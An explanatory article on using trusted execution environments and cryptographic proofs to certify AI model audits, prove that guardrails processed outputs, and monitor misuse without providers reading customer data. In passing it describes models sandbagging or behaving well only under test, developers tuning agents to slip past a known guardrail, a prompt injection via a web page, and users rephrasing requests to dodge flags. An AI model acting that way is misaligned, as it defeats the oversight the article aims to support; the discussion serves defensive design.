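| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which sat outside the protected area. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for a processor without a TEE. At the paper's prices, the audited version cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Most of the gap comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

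They acknowledge several other limits. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each verifier choose which maker to trust, but the secrets would then be only as safe as the weakest machine. The slow processor restricted the prototype to small tests. Users might also be able to reconstruct parts of the model by asking it many questions.

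Quantization is a bigger concern. The design lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the compressed model approximates the full one. The signed link between them proves how the compressed model was made, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's results, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although different context-length settings may explain some of the gap. A regulator should want an audit of the version that the public uses.

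Newer hardware makes this easier. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a similar system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They tested uncompressed models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that common operations took less than 11 percent longer than on the same machine without the extra measurements. For an evaluation, the claim is

score = Evaluate(model, tokenizer, test set)

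where the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. The hardware signs hashes of all four items.

They also dealt with data too large for protected memory. If records stay on an ordinary disk, the operator could alter them between the measurement and the test. The TEE therefore hashes each record as it reads it, together with the record's position, and multiplies the results:

combined hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

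The multiplication uses an arithmetic that keeps the product a fixed size. Because order does not affect a product, the TEE can read the records in random order, as training programs often need to do, and still get the expected value. If the operator swaps two records on the disk, their positions no longer match and the value changes. The measurements can add a lot of time when the task itself is light. Calculating word statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes with the measurements and 332 without. The difference was negligible when the whole collection fitted in protected memory.

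Each of these systems has its own protocol. *Cove*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies this as an obstacle to real audits, which can involve many parties with different secrets. It proposes building audits from reusable parts.

### Grading grant proposals

A public agency that uses AI to help assess grant proposals has reason to keep its scoring method secret, because applicants who know exactly how the model scores can write for the model instead of doing better science. But if applicants know nothing about the method, they cannot tell whether the agency applied its own rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes keeping the model and the scoring rubric secret while proving that the agency used them.

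When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a transparency log, so it cannot quietly change the rubric after seeing the proposals. For each proposal, software outside the TEE removes hidden text and other possible attempts to instruct the model, and records anything suspicious. The TEE scores the cleaned text and signs a bundle containing the evaluation, hashes of the original and cleaned proposals, the measurements and a timestamp. A panel of people makes the final decision.

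An applicant who appeals could ask an independent board to check the bundle. The board could confirm that the agency scored the right file with the approved rubric and did not edit the scores afterwards, but not that the rubric was fair. Bicakci notes that if the rubric favoured a certain style of proposal, attestation would prove only that the agency had applied the flawed rubric consistently.

The design is a proposal, with no prototype or measurements. Its cleaning step is a weak point because it runs outside the TEE, and an auditor has to repeat it to be sure it removed nothing relevant. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, since an agency that both writes the list and runs the evaluation has a conflict of interest. The same applies to an AI provider that decides which measurements to approve.

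### What a certificate is worth if the test is weak

The results in *Attestable Audits* show how little a certified score can mean. Only 1.78 percent of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A sample of 500 would contain about nine, too few to reveal much about how the model withstands a determined attacker. The toxicity rate of 2.4 percent represents 12 of 500 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.1 percent. Another AI model classified the replies as toxic or not, so the certified result includes its mistakes.

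In a separate comparison, the researchers compressed the model further, to 2 bits per weight. The 2-bit version gave more unusable answers on MMLU but the fewest toxic replies, 10 out of 500. The difference in toxic replies is small enough that it could be due to chance. But a model can score well on a toxicity test by being less capable, and a certificate that included only the toxicity score would not show this.

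A TEE would also produce a valid attestation for a score inflated by training on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret, as MLCommons does, helps prevent this, but then the public cannot judge the questions' quality and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator.

Anyone relying on the certificate must also assume that a model with the same hash will behave in use as it did in the test, although behaviour depends on the input. In the ToxicChat test, the system prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant, and a provider that deploys the same weights with a different prompt may get different behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and its hash would be the same in deployment.

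The certificate rules out fraud by the provider, such as inventing a score or swapping the model after the test. This proof is more useful when the test is demanding and failing it could keep a product off the market, because a provider whose model passes easily has little reason to cheat. Even then, the result can become outdated if somebody publishes a jailbreak that the test did not include, although the record in the log will still verify.

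## Proving that a safety filter ran on an output

A certified test score describes how a model behaved before anyone used it, but a guardrail works on individual messages, and a developer who promised one can later switch it off to save money. Jin and colleagues designed a way to attach a proof to a single response so that the recipient can check that a particular guardrail processed it.

The design is intended for AI agents. People with little experience can now build an agent and put it on a messaging service, where it answers strangers' questions. The developer may advertise that a guardrail checks everything the agent writes, but users cannot inspect the agent. The developer has a commercial reason to prevent inspection, since competitors could copy the agent's system prompt. The design therefore makes the guardrail public and keeps the agent secret.

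In the researchers' demonstration, a user on the messaging service Telegram asks a bot whether to put all of their $20,000 in savings into a newly launched digital token, and requests a proof with the answer. The bot advises against it.

### From the measurement to the signed answer

An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail, its settings and the code that connects the guardrail to the agent. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures the wrapper. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent only after this measurement, so the measurement reveals nothing about the agent. In the prototype, the wrapper also runs a relay that is the agent's only route to a language model. Every prompt, answer and request to use a tool passes through this relay, which applies the guardrail.

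Once the agent has an answer, the wrapper hashes the question and answer together and asks the TEE for an attestation. The signed document contains two values that matter here:

m = measurement of the wrapper

d = H(question, answer)

The user first checks that the signature leads back to the TEE's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. The user then compares m with the measurement computed from the published source code, and d with a hash of the question and answer on the screen. The check takes about five milliseconds and works offline.

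The hardware signs a hash of the wrapper's code without checking what the code does, so someone still has to read the code and confirm that no answer can get out without passing the guardrail.

The Telegram bot uses a simpler version in which the agent requests the attestation itself and the hash covers only the answer. The proof then shows that the guardrail processed the answer, but not which question the agent was answering. This hardly matters for the savings question, because the answer repeats the amount and the name of the token. If the answer were just "Yes, that's safe", a developer could present it with a different question.

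Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should have. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the test mainly shows that the researchers implemented them correctly.

### Delay and cost in the prototype

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and they tested it on ToxicChat. Loki, a fact checker, picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence, and they tested it on a set of factual questions.

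| Average time | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply to a ToxicChat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing an answer to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation takes another tenth of a second. The researchers attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the relays that carry network traffic in and out of the TEE. They report an average increase of 34 percent, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average 30 percent. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. An extra second is probably acceptable in a chat. With Loki the extra delay is about five seconds, but its users already wait 16 seconds for the fact check alone.

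The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. It cost more mostly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the whole guardrail software, including a small operating system, in memory, which requires a larger machine.

This overhead is low partly because the wrapper sent text to outside services for both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard instead of running them inside the TEE. The attestation proves that the wrapper submitted the text to a service offering Llama Guard and followed its verdict, but not that the service ran Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, and they leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service. This gap is substantial because the proof doesn't cover the component that decides what counts as harmful.

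### Valid proofs of bad answers

In the researchers' test, Llama Guard recognised 54 percent of the unsafe messages. Of the messages it flagged, 59 percent were unsafe. If a service with this guardrail received 1,000 similar unsafe messages, about 460 would get past it, and the service could attach a valid proof that the guardrail ran to each reply. Loki caught 81 percent of the false answers but also rejected 39 percent of the true ones.

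A user who receives a proof also needs to know the guardrail's error rates, preferably on messages like the ones the service handles. Somebody could measure these once for each version of the guardrail and publish them with that version's hash. Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage over certifying whole systems, because a developer who adopts a guardrail that others have already tested doesn't need to commission a new audit.

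Developers who act in bad faith are a harder problem. The proof stops them from skipping the guardrail or secretly weakening it, but they still control the agent. They can also read the guardrail's code, because users have to be able to read it. They can therefore study the guardrail's mistakes in private and build an agent whose harmful answers the guardrail will miss. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while misleading its readers. The proof could even make matters worse by persuading people to trust the agent, so the researchers warn against advertising it as proof that the agent is safe.

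The private agent is also a technical risk because the hardware does not measure it. If the agent can run its own code inside the TEE, it may be able to interfere with the wrapper. The researchers suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and fixing any weaknesses in the wrapper. They also want users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the wider community considers best practice, since few people will evaluate a guardrail themselves. That would require researchers to agree on which guardrails qualify and to keep testing them.

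A proof about one answer also doesn't cover what the agent does next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate a moment after presenting them. The prototype's relay partly addresses this by checking both answers and requests to use tools.

### One TEE or two

Jin and colleagues' prototype ran the guardrail's code in a TEE and the model elsewhere. A provider that runs its own model could put both in the same TEE, as in the earlier ransomware example. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes such a service, in which every input must pass through safety classifiers that are part of the measured software. Flagged material would go to another private system for a decision.

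If the model and the guardrail share a TEE, one attestation covers both. A reviewer can read the code and confirm that every prompt passes through the guardrail before reaching the model, and every answer before reaching the network. The user's text also stays hidden from the provider. However, the guardrail depends on everything else in the TEE. Gloria Z warns that a compromised operating system kernel could alter programs after start-up, and that a program included in the measurement might not run. Each update to the guardrail also changes the reference value for the whole service, unless the measured software loads and checks the guardrail separately, as WhatsApp's measured software does with models.

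A guardrail in its own TEE needs less code around it and can work with models from companies that do not use confidential computing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* uses a TEE to run a gateway between users and model providers. This gateway is meant to stop its operator from reading or altering messages, not to filter them. The paper also describes a similar gateway that signs a hash of each response.

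The model provider can still read the messages in this arrangement. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs OpenClaw in a Nitro Enclave and verifies its software, but whose prompts go to Anthropic's Claude. The TEE hides the prompts from Amazon but not from Anthropic. The proof also covers only text that goes through the gateway, which a person with direct access to the model can bypass.

No published measurements seem to compare the two arrangements. For a provider that wants to show it filters its own model, the shared TEE looks better because it closes the direct route to the model. Developers who rent a model from someone else usually have to use a separate TEE. Gloria Z notes that even with a shared TEE, the operator could start a second virtual machine without the guardrail. One way to prevent this is to ensure the second machine cannot decrypt the model.

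### Releasing weights only to safeguarded software

The key service can make the guardrail a condition for running the model by approving only versions of the software that include it. Anyone who removes the guardrail is then left with encrypted weights, as happened with the machine that reported 235 in the toy example.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early prototype built with the start-up Mithril Security. It lets the owner of a powerful model lease the model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The weights are accessible only inside an Intel SGX enclave, where the software also reports the borrower's usage and contains an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allies on these terms. The prototype ran on ordinary processors,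 and the institute acknowledged that it was too slow to deploy as it stood and that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The prototype did not include a guardrail, but the same method could enforce one.

Most later proposals for restricting where weights can run are meant to prevent theft. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping weights encrypted even while in use, with the model running in an attested TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design has the same aim. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic called it "just a sketch of our research". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine weights to "Weight Enclaves" that run only authorised software. Each enclave is an isolated network inside a single facility, not a TEE. None of these measures requires the approved software to include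 a guardrail, although whoever approves the software could add that requirement.

A post by Gloria Z, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to combining the two ideas. It proposes that the measured software include safety classifiers and that the model provider verify the attestation before releasing the key. The post is an outline, with no prototype.

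This can stop a customer who leases the model, an operator, or a thief who copies the encrypted files from removing the guardrail, but not a company that keeps an unencrypted copy of its own model. To restrain the company too, the weights would have to stay inside TEEs from the start of training, and someone else would need a say in releasing the key. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says TEEs could in principle be used throughout a model's life cycle, but notes that using them in training would require larger changes to infrastructure and make models harder for engineers to debug.

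### Proofs without trusted hardware

Unlike the methods described so far, cryptographic proofs of inference don't require trusting a chipmaker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from switching models later. For each response, the provider then computes a proof that the committed model produced that output from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation. Some of these proofs, such as zkLLM's, are also zero-knowledge, so they keep the weights secret.

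Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters in 90 seconds, for 6.4 cents per request. Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help users detect a substituted model and help outsiders verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

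| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (each token uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters) |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s, or 44 per second | About 111 tokens per second |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What one proof checks | Every token of the reply | One token by default |

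The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg, except for the relative proving time, which comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). That ratio compares proving time with the time an ordinary server takes to read in the prompt, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models.

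Both systems also produce proofs for a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly depending on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, which makes an exact proof difficult. In Sable's main test, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. The proof applies to the answers users receive only if the provider serves them the modified model.

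Checking only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM took 388 seconds, but its proofs disclose some of the weights. Song's method also samples the calculation, but it hides the weights and lets the provider run its model unmodified. With the default settings, a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still be sure of passing. Song argues that realistic ways to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, would make much more than half of the calculation wrong. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds on a GPU for one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

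None of this work targets guardrails. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove one run of the model and leave out the rest of the service. In Song's system, the proof does not cover the output of an outside classifier unless the provider makes a separate commitment to that classifier. A provider could in principle prove that a guardrail model processed an answer, but it would also have to prove that the verdict determined what the user received. In a TEE, the same measurement covers the guardrail and the code that acts on its verdict.

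Cryptographic proofs are also still much slower than TEEs. The TEE in Jin and colleagues' prototype added at most 38 percent to the time for each step, while the proofs take at least 41 times as long as running the model. A customer who distrusts chipmakers might accept that delay for occasional checks on important answers. But zero-knowledge proofs hide data from the person who checks them, not from the provider, which has to process the prompt to produce the proof. They can therefore show that a provider used the right model, but they do not let the provider check for misuse without being able to read the conversation.

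## Flagging misuse while the provider cannot read the content

In the ransomware example, software can connect the customer's three requests only if some system still holds Monday's request on Friday. But many businesses will use a model only if the provider keeps nothing. This conflict became a public dispute in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a system meant to resolve it.

OpenAI lists several problems that may become visible only over time. People may probe a safeguard repeatedly, coordinate across accounts, or disguise an attack as routine research. An agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen credentials. A thief using a bank's credentials looks like the bank until somebody notices unusual activity on the account.

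Customers in regulated industries often face rules on who may see privileged legal files, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Customers have told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data means notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Governments may also take an interest in stored conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as "now adjacent concepts".

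### The dispute over retention

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards, for approved partners. Customers of either had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. According to Anthropic's privacy pages, the company then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. The rule changed things only for organisations that had zero data retention. It also covered customers who rented the models through another company's cloud.

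Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse involves many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that software cannot detect this if it checks each exchange and then discards it. The company added that it wanted the data for monitoring and had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it described as a way to find patterns across interactions without letting its staff read them. OpenAI said some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) named Anthropic, though OpenAI had not.

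Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. It said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so Anthropic does not have the stored data from them that it had said effective detection requires.

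OpenAI published a white paper on Private Safety Processing on 22 September and, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, began rolling the system out in phases that day. The system covers business customers and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention, are unchanged. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation offered the system to approved customers who set up their own storage and met further technical requirements.

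Anthropic is also rolling out its system in phases and aimed to make it broadly available by late autumn. Its support pages now also cover zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for the newer Fable 5.2, but the company does not appear to have announced that the rollout is complete.

### Where the content sits and who gets the alert

Convective, a consultancy, describes Private Safety Processing, drawing on OpenAI's guide for customers. The model answers a request as usual. If a safety classifier refers the exchange for closer review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the location of each record, but no copy. Software can then review related records together. If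 it finds a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal giving a category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

The selection step matters for the ransomware example. If the classifier sees nothing suspicious in any of the three requests, the system stores them only by chance. With a sampling rate of 10 percent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of storing all three is

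0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. To catch this kind of attack, the classifier has to refer requests on much weaker suspicion than would justify blocking them.

Anthropic says its review covers "a rolling window of traffic", which suggests that it reads more than a selection of the traffic. The announcement does not give the window's length. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Letting a customer choose a one-day window would defeat the purpose of the review, so there is probably a minimum.

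| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where stored content sits | The customer's own storage; in some cases OpenAI's | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer opts for this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs to decrypt the records | The customer, if it opts for this |
| What automated software reads | Referred and sampled prompts and responses, across related interactions | A rolling window of traffic, across sessions and accounts |
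| Who receives what | OpenAI gets a category and a severity; the customer gets the full alert | The customer gets the flags; the announcement does not cover what Anthropic gets |
| Appeals | The customer can appeal to OpenAI and may choose to share content | The customer's staff review the flags; the announcement describes no appeal to Anthropic |
| Exemptions | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review | The announcement lists none |
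| Parts stated to run in a TEE | None in the August announcement | None in the September announcement |

The exemption for images exists because US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says other frontier providers have the same duty, so Anthropic presumably needs a similar exemption.

The two companies differ most in who receives the alert. If a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, or an employee is misusing the bank's account, the bank is the right recipient because it knows who should be doing what and its staff are allowed to read the conversation. Alerting the customer achieves little if the customer is planning the attack. Anthropic designed its system with large, well-known companies, for which this is less likely. OpenAI can suspend a malicious customer without the customer's help, but it has to decide based on a category and a severity.

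Both designs also make it harder to link activity across customers. A group with accounts at two companies would have its requests split between the companies' storage, under different keys. The provider could compare the signals, but two alerts reading "malware, high" would give it little evidence of whether they belong to the same attack. Neither announcement explains how review would work across customers' stores.

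OpenAI's promise that its staff will not read flagged content is conditional. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models. One alternative, Private Retention, stores content in encrypted form on OpenAI's own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Another, Safety Retention, allows OpenAI's staff to read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing, so a customer planning an attack would know to stop or move elsewhere.

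Even a very short safety signal discloses something about the content. Shiina and colleagues write that OpenAI's system limits what each review can disclose, but that the total over many reviews "remains an open issue". A signal with eight possible categories and four severities can take 32 values, so it carries at most five bits of information. A thousand such signals could carry up to 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of text. Software would reveal far less than this unless somebody had written it to leak data, which is one reason for customers to want to know which software is running.

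### Which parts run in a TEE

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its announcement that any part of its system runs in a TEE. OpenAI describes encryption, customer-held keys and limits on what its staff can see, while Anthropic describes the customer's storage, keys, access policies and audit logs. Any fuller technical commitment from OpenAI would appear in its white paper. Shiina and colleagues, who cite that paper, describe automated review and bounded signals but do not mention a TEE when discussing it. They refer separately to OpenAI's work on confidential hardware, which includes a project called Private Inference. Tetali argues in a talk for combining confidential computing with guardrails, but the abstract does not mention Private Safety Processing. Customers should therefore not assume that they can check an attestation of the review software unless OpenAI or Anthropic commits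 to providing one.

Encryption with the customer's key protects the records in storage, but the review software has to decrypt a conversation to judge it. If it does this on ordinary servers, an administrator with enough access could copy the text. Convective similarly notes that OpenAI promises that "personnel" will not see the content, but automated systems still process it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers pay their cloud company for storing the data, reading it and moving it out. The charges for moving data out suggest that at least some of Anthropic's review takes place outside the customer's account. This is consistent with a Wells Fargo executive's description, in which the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection.

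Customer-held keys still give customers real control. A customer can refuse access to the archive, and its cloud company's logs may show when the provider's software read a record. An intruder who broke into the provider's storage would find no copies. But customers have no evidence of what the software does with a record after reading it. An attested TEE could supply this evidence if somebody had also reviewed the code. Until then, customers rely on the provider's contracts, internal controls and reputation, as they did when the provider promised to keep nothing.

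### Declaring each disclosure first

In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany published CORDE ("Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement"), a design that does use TEEs throughout. Everything derived from a user's data stays inside the TEE unless the system first records the disclosure in a log that the user can read.

Suppose a guardrail flags a conversation and the software needs to send the provider a signal containing the category "malware". The software first sends a declaration to a ledger, a separate service in its own TEE. The declaration contains the exact text of the signal, its recipient and the reason for sending it. The software sends the signal only after the ledger confirms that it has added the declaration to the log. If the ledger cannot record the declaration, the software does not send the signal. The same rule applies when an agent sends a search query to a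 website.

A user also needs to know that the log is complete. The ledger numbers each user's records 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the user asks for them, the user's device sends a fresh random number, and the ledger signs a statement of the form

(user, random number, n)

where n is the number of the latest record. The device then checks that it has received every record from 1 to n, each with valid signed evidence. If the provider has removed record 17, the device notices the gap. If the provider replays last week's statement, the random number is wrong.

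A dishonest provider could try to run two ledgers, recording disclosures it wants to hide in one and showing users the other. Both would pass attestation, because both run the approved software. CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger its own signing key. Before sending any data, the user's device checks which ledger the AI service writes to, and it later accepts records only from that ledger. Another machine might also open saved conversations while the user is away, so the ledger holds the key to them and releases it only to machines that run the approved software and write to the same ledger.

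The researchers tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. An agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify.

| Average per task | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Requests to outside services | 18.54 | 18.54 |
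| Time spent on declarations | none | 0.80 s |
| Tasks completed successfully | 13.28% | 13.28% |

The declarations increased task time by only 0.44 percent, partly because the tasks were slow. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and running the model took nearly all the remaining time. If a faster model finished the same task in 15 seconds, the same declarations would add about 5 percent, which would still be acceptable for most uses. The baseline also ran in a TEE, so the 0.44 percent excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself. One ledger handled 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 tasks like those tested to run at once, and a provider could run more ledgers for more customers. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the log.

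CORDE also lets the provider investigate an incident without reading the conversation. In the café demonstration, where a web page tricked an agent into sending out a user's secret, the user finds the leak in the log and sends the provider a summary with the secret removed. The provider then asks a second AI agent, running inside the TEE, to read the saved conversation. That agent reports that the web page contained a malicious instruction, without revealing the secret. The system logs the report before sending it, so the user can see what the provider learned. Reports on individual conversations can provide context missing from summaries of overall usage, such as those from Anthropic's earlier tool Clio, and Shiina and colleagues note that investigating suspected abuse may require that context.

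As with any attested system, the guarantee depends on the hardware and on a review of the code. The researchers checked part of the code automatically, but they trust the program that runs the model not to send data out by itself. They do not cover timing attacks or anything a recipient does with the data later. They also assume that the provider avoids misconduct that would leave a trace. But a provider could, for example, hide a user's secret in an innocent-looking message. The log would contain the message, but the user might not recognise the leak. If too many of the ledger's machines crash at once, users lose access to their records.

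The log's openness is a drawback for catching misuse. Every user can read each signal about themselves, so a user planning an attack would learn which requests had triggered the guardrail and could rephrase them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems also inform the customer, but the customer is normally a company, and the person misusing the model may be one of thousands of its users. CORDE was built mainly to hold providers to account, and a provider that adopted it for safety monitoring would have to decide how soon to let users see the records.

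### Blocking a request and reviewing a month of them

A blocking guardrail acts before the user receives an answer. Unlike software that reviews a rolling window, it can work with only the current request and response. It needs no archive, so it is compatible with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. Fable 5 had both at launch. According to Forrester, its safeguards could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

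Review of a rolling window happens after the model has answered. In the ransomware example, by the time Friday's request completes the pattern, the customer already has the code from Monday and Wednesday. The provider can refuse the ransom note, suspend the account and perhaps warn somebody, but it cannot take back the code. Review is therefore most useful against long campaigns, where stopping the later steps prevents most of the harm. If a single answer could do great damage, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, only blocking that answer helps.

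Blocking can also tolerate a much higher error rate than review. When a blocking guardrail is wrong, the user gets an answer from a weaker model, and nobody has to investigate. Anthropic could therefore accept a fallback in up to 5 percent of sessions, although nearly all of those users presumably meant no harm. A false alarm in a review can lead to an investigation or a suspended account. If a provider's monitoring software flagged 5 percent of a billion sessions, the provider would have 50 million cases to resolve.

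### Why most flags are false

Even much lower error rates are a problem when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitoring software catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the software catches far more than the guardrail in Jin and colleagues' test, which caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages.

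True flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False flags = 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

About one flag in 1,050 is real. In Jin and colleagues' test, 59 percent of the messages the guardrail flagged were unsafe, but unsafe messages were also far more common there than in this example. A guardrail with the same error rates produces a much larger share of false flags when harmful requests are rarer.

Reducing the false alarms helps, though the rate has to fall a long way:

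| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 950 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 950 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

The table assumes that the software catches 95 percent of harmful requests in every row, but stricter rules for raising a flag usually let more of them through.

On an ordinary service, analysts rule out false flags by reading the flagged conversations. An analyst might see that a student is asking about the history of computer viruses and close the case. Reviewing a million flags at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 people working for a year. This is expensive but possible for a large company, and the 950 real cases would be among those the analysts read.

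A provider that cannot read the conversation sees only a category and a severity, such as "malware, high". If it suspends every flagged account, it acts on about a thousand innocent requests for each harmful one. If it ignores the flags, the monitoring has no effect. It could act on only the most severe flags, but the software also assigns the severity, and it may rate a wrong flag as high.

A second program could review every flag. If it had the same error rates as the first program and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 900 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, which is a manageable number. But the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is weak, because a request that looks like an attack to one AI model will often look like an attack to another, especially if the same company trained both.

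The provider could also look for repeated flags on one account, which is much of the reason for storing a month of traffic. However, many harmless accounts would be flagged repeatedly by chance. Suppose each account sends 1,000 harmless requests and receives one false flag on average. About 8 percent of accounts would then receive three or more, or 80,000 innocent customers out of a million. Real false flags would be spread less evenly. A company that tests banks' defences sends requests that resemble attacks every day, so it would accumulate flags despite doing nothing wrong. Reading the requests in context could help distinguish such a company from a criminal, but the provider would again have to rely on software for that judgement.

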